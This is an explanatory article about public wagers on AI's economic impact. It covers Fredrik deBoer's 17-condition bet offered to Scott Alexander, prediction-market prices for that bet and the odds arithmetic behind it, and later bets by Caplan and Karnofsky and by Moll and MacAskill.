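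When deBoer made his offer, productivity was growing far too slowly to reach those limits. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, reports that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. Three years at the 2025 rate would add about 8%, less than half the increase the condition allows.

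DeBoer was cautious about the 2025 figure and argued from history that AI's effects would be modest. He said the internet and the smartphone transformed culture, yet US productivity and GDP are growing at almost the same rates as in the mid-1990s. That comparison leaves out the boom in between, from about 1996 to 2004, when productivity grew by around 3% a year. Economists attribute much of that boom to computers, but it would still have fitted easily within his limits.

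### Alexander's answer

Alexander turned down the 2029 deadline but was willing to make the same bet for 2036. "My median for AGI is more like early 2030s," he replied, according to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, and he thought such profound economic effects might take a few years more. The two men seem never to have agreed on either date.

DeBoer called this a motte and bailey, a charge Marcus had also made against Alexander over image generation. He complained that people make extravagant claims about AI and retreat to longer deadlines when someone offers to bet. As he understood it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just predicted that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years. He argued that anyone who believed that should not find 18% unemployment extravagant.

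DeBoer had a point, but his challenge was better suited to someone like Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, than to Alexander. Suleyman said that same month that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, and anyone who believed that would have found deBoer's terms very favorable. Alexander had helped write "AI 2027", but he said when it came out that he gave only about a 20% chance to events moving that fast.

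In *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026, Alexander defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gave the "diffusion gap", the time between AGI's arrival and AI doing half of those jobs, a 25% chance of being less than three years and a 50% chance of being less than ten.

His reasoning about the gap is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor say about diffusion. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from invaluable for most jobs to in use at most jobs. AI has spread faster so far, so he halved that figure. AGI might shorten the gap further by doing the work of an IT department, installing itself and training the staff. Regulation could lengthen it, though he noted that it had delayed even the self-driving taxi company Waymo by only about five years.

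One reader challenged Alexander to back his 25% chance of AGI by 2027 with a bet, at three-to-one odds, that employment in knowledge work would start to collapse that year. Other readers objected that this confused what AI can do with what employers use it for. One of them multiplied the 25% by a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge work less than three years after AGI, which gave about a 6% chance of reaching that level by 2030. The calculation is rough, because the same breakthroughs might bring both early AGI and fast adoption, and some of deBoer's conditions could fail well before AI does half of knowledge work. Still, Alexander would have needed a 50% chance of winning to break even on a $5,000 bet at equal stakes. At 6%, his expected loss would have been about $4,400.

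If "the same bet" in Alexander's counteroffer meant the same thresholds, ten years of fairly ordinary growth could win it for him. GDP would grow more than 35% by 2036 at about 3.0% a year, and productivity would grow more than 20% at about 1.8% a year, well below its pace in 2025. To allow the same yearly rates as before, the ceilings would have to rise to about 172% for GDP and 84% for productivity. Alexander might well have lost on growth with those ceilings, because he expects GDP to take off only in the late 2030s and early 2040s. The two men would have had to renegotiate most of the 17 conditions.

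### The chance that all 17 conditions hold

A bet that requires many conditions to hold can be risky even if each one is likely. If each of deBoer's 17 conditions had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, his chance of winning would be 0.9^17, or 17%. Multiplying the April prices in the table gives 8%.

Traders thought his chances were far better than that. The price on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander*, which covers the whole set, was 60% on February 18, 2026, and 61% on February 23, the latest date available. Kling also put deBoer's chances at about 60%. With those chances and equal stakes, deBoer would have gained $1,000 on average (0.6 × $5,000 − 0.4 × $5,000).

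The difference between 8% and 61% comes from correlation between the conditions. An upheaval that halved the number of software developers would probably also raise unemployment and cut wages. The whole set can never be more likely to hold than its least likely condition, which traders put at 71%, so 61% is near the top of the possible range. Traders apparently saw a 29% chance of some occupational category losing half its jobs, and only about a 10% chance of another condition failing while that one held. The two sets of prices are two months apart, so the second figure is approximate.

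The individual prices probably overstate the danger. An 11% chance of unemployment above 18% within three years is very high, and one trader thought almost every condition had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Traders on Manifold use play money, and someone who paid 89 for a condition in April 2026 would wait almost three years to collect 100. Few people bother to correct a price for a return of about 4% a year. An automated trader running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 put the fair price of the whole set at 85% to 90%. Another trader found it interesting that AI models so consistently predict that AI will change little.

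### Wide limits and one narrow condition

Several traders complained that the limits were too wide for the bet to mean anything. One pointed out that deBoer would still win the money if growth came in just under his GDP ceiling, even though such growth would be unprecedented and would support Alexander's view of AI.

The complaint is right that a deBoer victory would be little evidence against Alexander's view. Suppose deBoer gave AI a 1% chance of breaking any of the conditions by 2029, and Alexander gave it 6%. If all 17 conditions held, the result would favour deBoer's view over Alexander's by a factor of only 99/94, or about 1.05. The offer did test forecasts like Suleyman's, but deBoer and Alexander hardly disagreed about the state of the economy in early 2029.

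In a comment on Kling's post, deBoer said he had set the limits so wide because he found it hard to choose thresholds that wouldn't make him lose if some catastrophe unrelated to AI occurred. Unemployment had reached about 15% during the pandemic. One reader suggested excluding any collapse that AI had not mostly caused. But the two men would then have needed a judge to decide what had caused a recession, and deBoer had chosen official statistics to avoid such arguments.

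A bet with a tighter limit on unemployment would have been more sensitive to AI's effects, but also to everything else that affects unemployment. Two members of a forum for effective altruists discussed a bet, at two-to-one odds, on whether US unemployment would average more than 8% in 2027. The one who expected high unemployment gave two reasons, faster AI progress and pessimism about US economic policy. If unemployment does reach 9%, nobody will be able to tell from the bet which reason was correct.

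The condition on occupational categories has the opposite fault, because it could fail by accident. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorts jobs into 23 major groups and more than 800 detailed occupations, and deBoer's wording doesn't make clear which he meant. Kling pointed out that deBoer could lose the bet if one small category shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. A trader on Manifold suggested interpreters and translators as a possible example, since AI already does their work fairly well.

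The number of categories makes a big difference. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing half its jobs within three years, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999^23 = 2%

for the major groups, and

1 − 0.999^800 = 55%

for 800 detailed occupations. On the narrow reading, deBoer would more likely than not have lost on this condition alone, even if the rest of the economy barely changed. A minimum size of a million jobs, as one of his readers proposed, would have removed most of the risk.

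DeBoer's proposed settlement date, February 14, 2029, is also a problem because the BLS usually publishes its detailed count of jobs by occupation almost a year after taking it. The newest count available that day would probably be from May 2027, little more than a year after the offer. The two men would have had to wait for a later count to find out whether an occupation had collapsed in 2028.

The size of the payoff also depends on who wins. If deBoer lost because AI had made the economy boom, any shares he owned would probably have gained far more than $5,000, and Alexander would hardly notice his winnings. Suppose a dollar is worth m times as much to Alexander in a disrupted economy as in a normal one. At equal stakes, his break-even probability is then

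1 / (1 + m)

If a dollar won would be worth only a quarter as much as a dollar lost to the writer betting against deBoer, he needs an 80% chance of winning instead of 50%. But if AI had put most writers out of work, a dollar won could be worth much more to him than a dollar lost, and the loss would hurt deBoer badly. Both are well-known writers, though, and being publicly right or wrong probably matters more to them than the $5,000.

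Kling thought that deBoer could win the bet and still be wrong about AI. He expected many or all of the 17 benchmarks to be breached within six to eight years. Alexander's median estimates are four years from AGI to AI that clearly surpasses the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and ten years for diffusion. He also expects, then, that superhuman AI will arrive while much of the economy is still adopting the earlier kind, so ordinary economic statistics in 2029 would do little to reassure him.

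### Caplan and Karnofsky's bet to 2044

Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, have a bet on world economic output that runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but can't decide whether the change will be good or bad, so Caplan called the bet "feast-or-famine". Karnofsky wins $5,000 if real world output in any year up to the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation.

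Karnofsky breaks even if his probability of winning is 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. World output would have to grow by 7.2% a year for 20 years to quadruple, whereas growth of 3% a year would multiply it by only 1.8. Output would also quadruple if it grew by 3% a year until the end of 2039 and then by 21% a year for five years. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period of human history, so ordinary booms and recessions are unlikely to decide the bet.

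To get around the weakness of official statistics, Caplan and Karnofsky agreed to measure output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". If AI systems were building huge amounts in outer space for their own purposes, and statisticians ignored it because no human bought or sold any of it, Caplan would still have to count it.

Deciding the result requires judgement, and Caplan is both a bettor and the judge. The wording gives Karnofsky some protection, because he wins if Caplan finds it "plausible" that output crossed either threshold. Caplan also named three people to decide the result if he can't. Even so, a reader joked that the world economy might end up at 3.99 times its 2024 size.

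The famine half of the bet is worth less to Karnofsky than it seems. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the result is known, the bet will still have an official winner, but nobody pays. A catastrophe that halved world output might well kill one of them. Caplan had avoided this problem in his bet with Yudkowsky by paying in advance.

### A bet on 15% growth in a year

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, agreed on a bet whose deadline falls between those of the other two bets. MacAskill wins if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. He stakes $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Three other people joined on the same terms, which brought the total to $60,000 on fast growth and $240,000 against it.

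The break-even probability for MacAskill's side is 20%. Moll's acceptance suggests he thinks such growth is less likely than that, but someone could agree with him and still expect AI to transform the economy by 2040. He and MacAskill disagree about the speed of AI's effects, but not necessarily about its dangers.

The two men negotiated the terms in public over two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the document that records them, settles several questions that deBoer's offer left open. It specifies the government data series and the release that decides a close result. It also measures growth from the previous peak. Without that rule, a slump from 100 to 85 followed by a recovery to 100 would count as growth of 17.6%, and MacAskill could win because of a deep recession. If statisticians start counting AI systems in the population, the bet will still divide GDP by the number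 of humans.

MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. This partly answers the objection that money would be worth less to the believer in AI if he won. A sudden jump in growth might make MacAskill richer and $40,000 less useful to him, but it would also make work on AI safety more urgent. The money could equally arrive too late to help.

Alexander's most likely scenario would split these bets between the two sides. He expects AGI in 2031, AI doing more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s, and GDP that "goes vertical" around then and in the early 2040s. If that happened, deBoer would probably win in 2029, Moll would win at the end of 2033, and Caplan would owe Karnofsky $5,000 by 2044.
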